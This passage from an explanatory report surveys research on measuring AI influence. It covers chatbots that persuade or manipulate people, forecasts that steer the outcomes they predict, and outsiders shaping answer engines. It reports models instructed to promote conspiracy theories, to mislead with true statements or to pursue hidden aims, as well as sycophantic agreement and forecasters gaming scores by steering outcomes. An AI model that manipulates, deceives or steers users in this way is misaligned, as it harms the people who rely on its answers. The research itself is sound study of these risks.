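$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the smallest effect the researchers want to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of people's ratings, a measure of how widely they vary, after allowing for where each person started. If $\sigma$ is 15 points, 36 people per group are enough to detect an effect of 10 points, but detecting one point takes 3,600. This is one reason there are so many experiments on chatbots that try to persuade and so few on chatbots that don't.

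A trial large enough to detect a one-point shift in opinion about a candidate could also, in a close local race, change who wins.

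## Telling belief change that follows the evidence from manipulation

An assistant that talks people out of a false belief and one that talks people into it can have the same performative power, because the measure ignores direction. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) produced both effects in one experiment, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. They told the chatbot to argue against the theory with some participants and for it with others. Belief started at about 55 on a 0–100 scale, then fell by 12.1 points in the first group and rose by 13.6 in the second. The difference in size between the two changes could be due to chance.

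Most people would welcome the first result and object to the second. Defining what makes an influence manipulative is harder, and several tests are in use.

### Four tests that can disagree

One test is whether the influence is hidden. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), drawing partly on the philosopher Daniel Susser and his co-authors, describes a manipulative assistant as one that pursues an aim the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect. On this view, someone who argues openly for a position is only persuading.

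Another test is whether the influence bypasses the person's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons and succeeds only if they hold up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids that scrutiny, for example by making someone feel guilty or inventing a deadline.

The easiest test is whether the assistant said anything false, because a fact-checker can check a transcript claim by claim. Another test is whether the person would reject the result on reflection. Sharma and colleagues use a version of this test when they treat a user's later regret as a sign that the user acted against their own values.

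Suppose a man asks a broker's AI assistant whether he should start investing. The broker has told the assistant to favour the broker's own fund, so it describes that fund's returns and never mentions cheaper rivals. He invests, and is still happy with his choice when he later learns about the instruction. The influence was hidden, but every claim was true. It is debatable whether the influence bypassed his reasoning, because he weighed the evidence he had, but the broker had chosen it. Now suppose a smoker asks her assistant to frighten her into quitting. Nothing is hidden or false and she is glad of the result, but the method works through fear.

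Shen and colleagues avoid having to choose by treating hiddenness, exploitation of weaknesses and tailoring to the individual as features an influence can have to different degrees. They judge separately whether the influence is wrong, based on whom it benefits, how vulnerable the person is and whether she can undo the action. An auditor using their approach would have to report several findings instead of one verdict.

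Article 5 of the EU's AI Act combines several of these tests and adds further conditions. It bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", to materially distort people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect. The ban applies only if people also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

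The chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories was certainly deceptive, but a higher rating on a slider is not a decision and did no significant harm. Experiments can give good evidence that people would have decided differently, but they can hardly show significant harm, because researchers cannot ethically cause it. Akbulut and colleagues measured milder outcomes partly for this reason. A case under Article 5 would therefore also need evidence from real use.

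### Scoring belief change against the truth

Where a question has a known answer, researchers can measure whether an assistant's influence depends on the truth. Suppose they have an assistant argue for one side of a factual question and choose at random whether that is the true side. It moves people 20 points when it argues for the true side and 15 when it argues for the false one. Call these shifts $s_T$ and $s_F$. Then

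$$a = \frac{s_T + s_F}{2} = 17.5, \qquad b = \frac{s_T - s_F}{2} = 2.5$$

Here $a$ is the part of the influence that doesn't depend on the truth, and $b$ is the part that does. The shift is $a + b = 20$ points when the assistant is right and $a - b = 15$ points when it is wrong. If people's beliefs followed only the truth, they would move towards it whichever side the assistant took, and $a$ would be zero. A developer who tests only true claims and finds a shift of 20 points therefore can't tell whether people responded to the evidence or just to the assistant.

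The effect on a live assistant's users also depends on how often the assistant is right. If it took the true side nine times in ten, people would move 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 15 = 16.5 points towards the truth on average. Nearly all of that gain comes from the assistant's own accuracy, so users would have little protection if somebody took it over and changed its instructions.

Squared error gives a stricter score. It treats a belief as a probability between 0 and 1 and squares its distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If the assistant raises belief in a true claim from 0.5 to 0.7, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.09. If it raises belief in a false claim from 0.5 to 0.65, the error grows from 0.25 to 0.42. The average error over the two claims rises slightly, from 0.25 to about 0.256, even though people moved further towards the truth than away from it, because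 squaring gives large errors more weight. With these effects, the assistant would have to take the true side at least 52% of the time to make people more accurate on average.

### What the conspiracy experiments show

Costello and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 people in all, and their results can be split in the same way. The table counts the argument against a theory as the true side because an AI fact-check rated 91% of the theories false. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the researchers allowed the chatbot to lie.

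| Chatbot | Shift when arguing for the theory | Shift when arguing against it | Part blind to truth | Part that depends on truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 12.9 | −0.8 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 20.2 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
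| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 19.7 | −1.2 |

When the chatbots were free to lie, they moved people about as far on average whether they argued for the truth or against it. In the first experiment, however, large shifts toward the truth were more common. 16% of people moved 40 points or more when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

The clearest protection came from the models' own behavior, and it lasts only while their safeguards or instructions stay in place. GPT-5.2, which the researchers tested alongside Claude, Gemini and Grok, followed the instruction to promote a theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations,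 and in the rest its arguments had 64% of the effect they had without that instruction.

When the chatbot was instructed to be accurate, the share of clearly false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, but belief in the theories still rose by 4.6 points. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for example by stressing suggestive facts and omitting context. More persuasive models tended to be less accurate in the *Science* study of political persuasion, but an auditor who checked only for false claims would miss most paltering. A chatbot can also improve people's beliefs partly with bad evidence, which a score based only on outcomes would count as a success. In the first experiment, nearly 12% of the claims that the chatbot made against conspiracy theories were false.

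The people in the experiment were poor judges of what was happening. Those whose theory the chatbot promoted found it more informative, rated its arguments as stronger and gained more trust in AI than those whose theory it attacked. Yet a second conversation that corrected the false claims easily undid the belief, lowering it by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But the correction came immediately, and few people misled by a live assistant will get one.

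The truth had a larger advantage in what people would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts and rated how likely they were to share them. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by about 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it, but rose by at most 9 points after a chatbot promoted it. Nobody published anything, and because all participants began unsure, the results may not apply to committed believers.

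### Questions with a definite answer

People are no better at resisting arguments for false claims on ordinary factual questions than on conspiracy theories. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave 123 students 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of them with a chatbot running on GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the student. Students adopted its answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

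The student had been unsure about the fifth question, which partly explains the very high rates. Across Jones and colleagues' four experiments, arguing for the truth helped only when people already felt very confident in their answer.

The students learned from a chatbot's record when they found out the correct answer after each conversation. A chatbot that had been right four times persuaded 95% of them on the fifth question, while one that had been wrong four times still persuaded 61%. In experiments without this feedback, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%. Someone who asks about a historical event or a quarrel with a friend may never get such feedback, so a year of use may not teach them when to distrust an assistant. The students could tell that a chatbot was often wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to be making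 mistakes as following instructions to mislead them, so users' reports are weak evidence of a hidden aim.

### Counting manipulative tactics

Checking a model for manipulation before release would be easier if developers could look only at transcripts, without measuring anyone's beliefs. The harmful-manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues tested whether this works. Its 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, divided money between two investment funds or chose between two food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and was instructed either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive anyone. Afterwards participants could back their choice with money, for example by giving up part of a bonus for a trial of the supplement.

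A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. Gemini used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8% otherwise. Both versions changed more minds on policy questions than the cards did, but there was no detectable difference between the version told to manipulate and the one that wasn't.

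The explicit instructions did strengthen existing views more in the investment task, and they made people more likely to switch sides in the supplement task. Beliefs changed less in conversations with more appeals to guilt or fear, and more in those that disparaged other groups. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. No tactic was significantly correlated with what participants did afterwards. Results from India usually differed from those in the UK and the US, so a test in one country is a poor guide to another.

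Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of outcomes "persuasive efficacy" because beliefs can change through good arguments as well as manipulation. A count of tactics, by contrast, measures how the model behaved but not whether anyone's beliefs changed.

In their Puppet study, Shen and colleagues looked for the same link in everyday advice. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o about things like loneliness, investing or privacy. In most versions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. A harmful aim might be to make a lonely user depend on the chatbot. Participants rated a related statement, such as that AI can provide emotional support, before and after the conversation.

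The researchers then applied the prompts from several published systems for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion to all the conversations. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness had a detectable correlation with the size of the belief change, and it was weak (0.14). Language models' direct predictions of the change correlated more strongly, at 0.38 to 0.46. But their typical error was 20 to 22 points, hardly better than guessing the average change for everyone, since the changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points.

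Puppet is a fairly harsh test of the detectors. It measures the size of a belief change in either direction, so someone the chatbot put off counts as much as someone it won over. GPT-4o also played the adviser in the conversations and then produced all the detectors' scores. Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still spot manipulative language, as they were intended to. Even so, Puppet and the Gemini results together suggest that a developer can't treat a low count of manipulative tactics as evidence that a model has little capacity to steer people.

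### Regret in real conversations

Neither experiment tested whether people would reject the influence on reflection. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in what users wrote in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, all from one week in December 2025. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048%.

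Regret was a poor guide to false belief. Most users who had adopted conspiracy theories or similar ideas said they still believed them, even when they had lost money or relationships by acting on them. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with signs of a false belief got more thumbs-up ratings than average, while those with signs of actions against the user's values got far fewer. Users can regret a bad message because they see its consequences, but they have no reason to regret a false belief until they discover that it is false.

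Claude most commonly risked distorting a user's view of reality by agreeing, often emphatically, with what the user already thought. It rarely invented facts, users often sought the agreement, and there was no sign of a hidden aim. Many of these conversations would therefore raise few concerns under two of the four tests, though some users ended up further from the truth.

Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation in isolation, so they missed people who regretted something later and never told Claude, and their figures are likely too low. An experiment can test more directly whether a change of mind survives reflection, by telling people what influenced them and asking again. When Costello and colleagues did this, belief in the conspiracy theories fell sharply. When Salvi and colleagues told book buyers about the sponsorship, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage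 points.

### Questions with no agreed answer

Scores based on the truth don't work for a question like whether to adopt ranked-choice voting. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an assistant's influence on such questions by comparing it with a process that people already consider fair. The paper uses the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. A random sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree and then answers the survey again. People can accept this comparison even if they disagree about which way opinion ought to move, as long as they agree that the poll is a good way to move it.

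Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, voting rules, climate policy and chatbot behaviour from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six leading models. Three-quarters discussed one of the poll topics, and the rest discussed travel. Nobody told the models to persuade anyone.

The conversations tended to move average opinion on a proposal in the same direction as the polls had. This held for the proposals about chatbots and those about American politics, but not among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, though participants liked some much more than others. But in the polls, opinions had become less spread out and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed. Neither happened after the conversations, and the spread of opinions grew slightly, though not clearly more than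 in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may agree with users more than people with opposing views would.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Someone has to choose the briefing materials and experts for a poll, and the idea that deliberation makes influence legitimate comes from Western liberal democracy. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. An assistant could do better than a poll by giving people a relevant fact that the briefing materials omitted, but this would lower its score. Similar results don't show that people changed their minds for similar reasons, so a firm that trained its model to match the polls could get a good score with manipulative methods.

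An overall match could also hide the cases that matter most. If an assistant moved opinion in the same direction as the polls on 60 proposals but in the opposite direction on five that affected its owner's profits, the overall association could easily remain positive. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and an auditor should probably begin with those that benefit the owner.

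## Measuring forecasts that change the outcome they predict

A forecaster can be scored once the outcome is known, but the forecast may have helped to bring that outcome about. Suppose a website publishes the probability that each of thousands of restaurants will close within a year. Suppliers who see a high figure stop selling to that restaurant on credit, which makes it more likely to close. The website can then improve its record either by learning more about restaurants or by steering them towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

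### A better score for a worse forecast

Suppose a certain kind of restaurant closes with probability $q = 0.2 + 0.5p$ once the website has published the forecast $p$. Only a forecast of 0.4 comes true, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A common way to score forecasts is squared error, and its expected value has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p-Y)^2\right] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

$Y$ is 1 if the restaurant closes and 0 if it doesn't. The first part is the penalty for misstating the probability. The second is the uncertainty that remains even when the forecast is right, and it shrinks as $q$ gets closer to 0 or 1.

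| Published forecast | Probability of closure | Penalty for misstating it | Remaining uncertainty | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

A forecast of 0 is miscalibrated, since one in five of these restaurants still closes. It gets the best score anyway, because it prevents enough closures to make the outcome easier to predict. The restaurants gain from this, while suppliers who believed the forecast lose money. For weaker restaurants, with $q = 0.3 + 0.5p$, the honest forecast is 0.6, but the website gets its best score by forecasting certain closure, after which 80% close.

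Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that it rewards honesty when forecasts don't affect outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no such rule guarantees honesty when forecasts affect outcomes. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never the honest one.

### Learning and steering

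Hardt and colleagues split a forecaster's expected error into a part it can reduce by learning and a part it can reduce by steering. Let $R(\phi,\theta)$ be the expected error of forecast $\theta$ on the outcomes that occur while forecast $\phi$ is public. Then the error of publishing $\theta$, which they call performative risk, is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = R(\phi,\theta) + \left[R(\theta,\theta) - R(\phi,\theta)\right]$$

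The first term measures the error of $\theta$ under present conditions, and the term in brackets measures how much that error rises or falls because publishing $\theta$ changes those conditions. If the website currently publishes 0.4 and switches to 0, the first term rises from 0.24 to 0.40, because 40% of these restaurants currently close. The term in brackets is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20, so the total error falls by 0.04, to 0.20.

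Ordinary supervised learning, which fits a model to past outcomes, reduces only the first term. Hardt and colleagues prove a limit on what it gives up:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta_{\text{learning}}) \le \mathrm{PR}(\theta_{\text{best}}) + 4LP$$

$P$ is the forecaster's performative power, and $L$ is the most the error can change per unit of change in the outcome. If suppliers hardly read the website, so that the slope is 0.005 instead of 0.5 and the honest forecast is still 0.4, $P$ is 0.003. With $L = 1$, steering can cut the error by at most 0.012 (the actual gain is less than a millionth). A forecaster with little power therefore does almost as well by predicting honestly as by any other strategy.

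With a slope of 0.5, the bound is useless. Starting from 0.4, the website can shift the chance of closure by at most 0.3, by forecasting that closure is certain. That makes $4LP$ equal to 1.2, although squared error can't exceed 1 and steering reduces it by only 0.04. The bound makes two worst-case assumptions, that the learned forecast disturbs the conditions it learned from and that the best forecast moves outcomes by $2P$, the furthest apart any two actions can put them. In the example, publishing 0.4 disturbs nothing, and the best forecast, 0, moves the outcome by only 0.2. The bound also ignores the 0.16 of extra error that a forecast of 0 has under present conditions.

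An auditor would also struggle to clear a forecaster with this result, because the formula requires an upper bound on performative power and an experiment on one forecast gives only a lower bound. Oesterheld and colleagues offer a bound that is easier to use. With squared error and a yes-or-no event, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true probability by at most the slope times the forecast's distance from one half. For a forecast of 0, the bound is 0.25 and the actual difference is 0.20.

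### Estimating the effect of a forecast

The simplest experiment is to make a forecast for every restaurant, publish a random half and compare closure rates. The website should record two forecasts for each restaurant, one assuming publication and one assuming no publication, because publishing a forecast may change the chance that the restaurant closes. Nobody outside the website sees the withheld forecasts, so their accuracy can only come from learning. If the published forecasts are much more accurate, influence may account for some of the difference.

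Measuring how the closure rate varies with the published forecast requires publishing different forecasts for similar restaurants; withholding forecasts isn't enough. If 35% close after a forecast of 0.3 and 45% after a forecast of 0.5, the slope is 0.5. Distinguishing those rates takes roughly 400 restaurants per group. The website's operators could avoid publishing forecasts they don't believe by choosing at random among the forecasts of several models they consider equally good.

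The effect of small changes to a forecast is a poor guide to the effect of large ones. In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a bank run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the chance of a run that results from publishing them. An experiment that varied the forecast slightly around 10% would find that each added percentage point raises the chance of a run by 0.4 points. Extending that slope to a forecast of 100% gives a 46% chance of a run, but their formula gives about 95%.

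Where nobody can randomize, researchers can compare places or dates, but this is difficult when the forecaster is good, because high forecasts will precede closures even if no supplier reads them. The comparison is informative only if something unrelated to the restaurants' prospects determined when or where the forecasts appeared, such as a technical fault that delayed publication in some towns. Credit ratings and central bank projections raise the same difficulty.

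The effect of an election forecast is even harder to measure, because voters may swing towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (an underdog effect), and the two can cancel out in the vote share. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that Simon had these effects in mind in 1954, but his argument includes no estimate of how many voters react.

Researchers can show different forecasts to random groups of people and ask how they intend to vote. They can also vary the format without misleading anyone, since a 52% vote share and an 80% chance of winning can describe the same race. To measure the effect on actual results, they would have to randomize whole districts. If vote shares vary by about five points after allowing for past results, detecting a one-point effect takes around 400 districts per group, but the US House has only 435 seats. News coverage would also carry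 the forecasts into districts where researchers had withheld them.

### When people believe that an AI has predicted them

An AI can change behaviour without publishing any number. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four experiments with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle. In the main task, participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held one dollar. The second held three dollars if an AI had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before participants chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more.

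In the largest study, 45% of participants gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15.3% when a random device had filled the box. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no detectable difference. In hypothetical scenarios about jobs and phone offers, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than predictions by AI. No AI made predictions in any of the experiments, so participants were responding to their belief that it could.

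In the last experiment, people played five rounds and saw the results after each one. For half of them, the supposed AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, and for the other half that they would take one. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. The rise came from the group predicted to take both boxes. Their second box was always empty, so anyone who took only that box got nothing. Learning from the payoffs probably explains much of the rise. Even so, someone who judged the AI only by its track record would have concluded that it was getting better at prediction.

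### How accurate AI forecasters are

AI systems now predict events about as well as very good human forecasters. In September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, the gap had been about 20 points. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual bot.

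The comparison with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments, is more contested. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* bases its claim on a benchmark that the institute runs. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it is the superforecasters' own company, but the objection is sound. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, calculated that none of the benchmark's 527 entrants, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market prices they were given. Even so, de Neufville (2026) now thinks language models are close to the best people, as he writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier he had argued that they couldn't compete. He works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters.

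These scores probably reflect learning, because few people act on a tournament forecast about whether an American state will restrict data centres. Betting ties forecasts more closely to the outcome. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A large bet also moves the price, which other people read as a forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove in a simple model that when each trader has little weight, the market price settles close to a forecast that comes true. This result would be less reassuring if a few AI systems, or many copies of one, placed most of the bets.

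### Removing the reward for steering

One remedy is to forecast what will happen under each possible response. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever a forecast gives more than a 50% chance of many Covid cases, and distancing always works. A high forecast then prevents the cases and a low one allows them, so no single forecast can be right. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that a pair of forecasts, one with distancing and one without, can both be correct. This works only if the forecast affects cases solely through the government's decision. If frightened people also stay at home on their own, even the paired forecasts can change the outcomes they predict.

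Conditional forecasts give a forecaster a new reason to misreport, because it can influence which response people choose. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) illustrates this with an example that fits the restaurants. Suppose a town can try to save a restaurant with scheme A, which works half the time, or scheme B, which works a quarter of the time. An honest forecaster leads the town to A and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead says that A works only 20% of the time, the town picks B, and the forecaster's honest forecast for B has a lower expected error of 0.19.

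Hudson's solution uses two forecasters and scores each by how much more accurate it is than the other, while the town trusts the more favourable forecast for each scheme. If one forecaster understates A, the town still chooses A because it trusts the other's honest forecast, and the dishonest forecaster has the larger error, 0.34 compared with 0.25. If both steered the town to B, both would become more accurate but neither would gain an advantage. Hudson proves that the town chooses the best option at every equilibrium. The main proofs assume that the forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson tested the idea only in a toy environment. Two forecasters trained on the same data could also share mistakes.

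Boeken and colleagues propose changing the score instead, so that it penalizes only misstating the probability. In the restaurant example, a forecast of 0.4 scores a perfect 0, while a forecast of 0 scores 0.04. Nobody sees the true probability, but an evaluator can estimate the penalty from two similar restaurants with the same forecast. If $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ record whether each one closes, and they close independently, $(p-Y_1)(p-Y_2)$ averages out to the penalty, $(p-q)^2$. This method doesn't work for a national election, because there is no second outcome to use.

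### Whether a system that only predicts is safe

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safer by building systems that answer questions and never act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a system but acknowledges that answers affect the world through the people who use them. The restaurant website only publishes a number, and it can still shift closures by 30 percentage points.

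A system could also come to steer without anyone rewarding it for it, and Hudson lists several ways this might happen. A model might search over possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep whichever system has the best record, which favours systems that steer. Or a model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it can influence outcomes.

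Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to close off the first two routes. They would train a predictor on fixed data, with no signal from the effects of its own forecasts, and forbid developers from choosing between versions by their accuracy after release. Data for later training runs could include the outcomes. Suppose the restaurant website began by publishing 0 and retrained its predictor each year. After 20% of restaurants closed, it would publish 0.2. After 30% closed, it would publish 0.3, and each retraining would halve the forecast's distance from 0.4. The forecast would never return to 0, because ordinary retraining doesn't compare the errors that different published forecasts would cause.

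They also prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor is at most the share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by the factor by which training might accidentally increase that share. They argue that both quantities are small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, but they don't measure either one. Their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse or interactions between several predictors, and the method for preparing the data exists only as a list of requirements. The proposal gives a good reason to expect less deliberate steering from such a system, but the system's performative power stays the same, so an intruder who changed the website's 0.4 to a 1 would close just as many restaurants.

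Honesty also doesn't settle which forecast to publish when more than one would come true. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% are both honest and have the same expected error, 0.09. Retraining would move any starting forecast below 60% to 10%, and any above 60% to 90%. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate code with "explicit, audited criteria", so whoever writes those criteria decides whether the bank will probably survive.

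## Measuring influence that outsiders gain over an assistant's answers

An assistant's answers may change even when the firm that runs it changes nothing, because others keep changing the web pages it reads. A manufacturer, a marketing agency or a propaganda office can do this without the firm's cooperation or knowledge. Performative power counts only what the firm itself could change, so it doesn't measure how far outsiders steer people through the firm's service.

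### How an answer engine builds a reply

When someone asks which washing machine to buy, an answer engine usually turns the question into search queries and retrieves pages. It then selects the most promising ones, and a language model summarizes them and cites some. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) observed these steps by sending 651 questions about American home internet service to GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model with web search. On average, it consulted 26 pages per question and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages it ranked first but only 3.5% of those it ranked 11th to 20th, and it never cited a page that its search hadn't retrieved.

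Outsiders can influence each step in producing an answer. A publisher can write a page that matches the questions people ask, so that the engine retrieves it. The page's wording can then affect whether the model selects it and what the summary says. Advertisers can buy labelled space beside some answers, and they can also pay for reviews and forum posts that the engine may treat as independent evidence. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe companies that sell this as a service, spreading content across sites such as Reddit and tracking how often the engines cite it. Propagandists can publish in bulk on subjects that few others write about.

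In 46% of the cases where the OpenAI model named a brand that the question hadn't mentioned, none of the pages it cited mentioned that brand either. These names presumably came from the model's training data, so an auditor who reads only the cited pages would miss anything outsiders had put into that data.

### A second measurement

Hardt and colleagues' definition adapts easily to outsiders:

$$P_{\text{out}} = \sup_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}\left(z(u), z_g(u)\right)\right]$$

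$G$ is the set of things an outsider could publish, and $z_g(u)$ is what person $u$ would do if the outsider published $g$ and the service stayed the same.

If the firm's action set included every possible answer, an outsider who works only through the answers could never have more power than the firm. But the firm's figure would not measure how much of that power outsiders could gain. Suppose two engines have the same performative power, but one reads only vetted websites and the other reads the whole web. Outsiders probably have far less power over the first. If an auditor counts only the modest changes a restrained firm might make, the firm's figure can also be low while outsiders steer its users far.

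The remedy also depends on the source of the influence. Qiu and Mei point out that paid advertising, a platform's preference for its own products and steering by third parties can look the same in an answer. They call for disclosure of advertising, antitrust enforcement against self-preference and better platform security against third-party steering.

Researchers can measure an outsider's influence in two stages. First they vary what the outsider publishes and record how the engine's answers change, which requires no human participants. Then they show people answers with and without that change, at random, and record what people do. Suppose a manufacturer rewrites its pages, and the share of answers that recommend Brand A rises from 20% to 50%. In the second experiment, 30% of people who see a recommendation for Brand A buy it, compared with 6% of those who don't. The manufacturer's effect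 on purchases is the product of the two effects:

$$(0.50 - 0.20) \times (0.30 - 0.06) = 0.072$$

Purchases of Brand A rise by 7.2 points, from 10.8% to 18%. If either effect is zero, the product of the two effects is also zero, so a campaign that changes many answers may influence no one, and a very persuasive answer doesn't help an outsider who can't get the engine to give it.

Multiplying the averages gives the right result only if the two effects are unrelated across questions. Suppose half the questions come from undecided shoppers, whom a recommendation moves by 40 points, and half from shoppers who have nearly decided, whom it moves by 8, so the average is still 24. If the manufacturer's pages change 60% of the answers to undecided shoppers and none of the others, the average change in answers is still 30 points, but purchases rise by 0.5 × 0.6 × 40 = 12 points. If the pages instead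 change 60% of the answers to shoppers who have nearly decided and none of the others, purchases rise by 2.4 points. Researchers should therefore multiply the two effects for each type of question and then average the results.

### From the page to the answer

Research on the first stage mostly concerns generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of shaping web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the idea in a 2024 paper. They rewrote pages, for example by adding statistics and citations, and improved the pages' visibility in AI-written answers by up to 40%, according to Chu and Hou's summary in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026). That figure measures a page's place in an answer, not readers' behaviour. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) points out that such tests assume the engine has already retrieved the page and would still retrieve it after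 the rewrite.

Later work found smaller effects. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested optimization methods on question answering and product recommendations and found most of them largely ineffective. Chen and Koudas examined the advice that agencies commonly sell, such as adding a block of frequently asked questions. Pages with such a block got 18% more citations than pages without one. But among pages on the same website, those with a block got 3.4% fewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Popular websites are more likely to have these blocks, and engines cite popular websites more often for other reasons.

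Among pages on the same website, those whose titles matched people's questions better by one standard deviation got 14% more citations. But all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in the OpenAI model's citations within a website, while how often its search retrieved each page and how high it ranked the page explained 32%. These are associations from 2026, for questions that the researchers' clients cared about. The data came through the developer interface, which may not behave like the consumer app. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) traces the same steps in the web version of ChatGPT.

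An optimizer who succeeds in ordinary search may not succeed with an assistant. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues gave Google and four AI systems 1,000 requests for product rankings. On average, only 4% to 15% of the websites in each comparison appeared in both the AI system's citations and Google's top ten.

### When every brand optimizes

To test what happens when companies compete for recommendations, Chu and Hou gave three language models lists of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand such as CeraVe and nine from brands they had invented. When the price, rating and other specifications were identical, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 trials. But Chu and Hou estimated that an invented brand needed a rating only 0.075 stars higher to win half the time in a direct comparison.

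Marketing language could have the same effect as a better product. When the researchers added made-up clinical evidence to an invented brand's description, the models chose that brand over the well-known one 73% of the time, compared with about 4% without the evidence. With the evidence, the rate was 55% for Claude Sonnet and 99% for Gemini 3 Flash. Warnings about limited stock led the models to choose the invented brand only 12% of the time.

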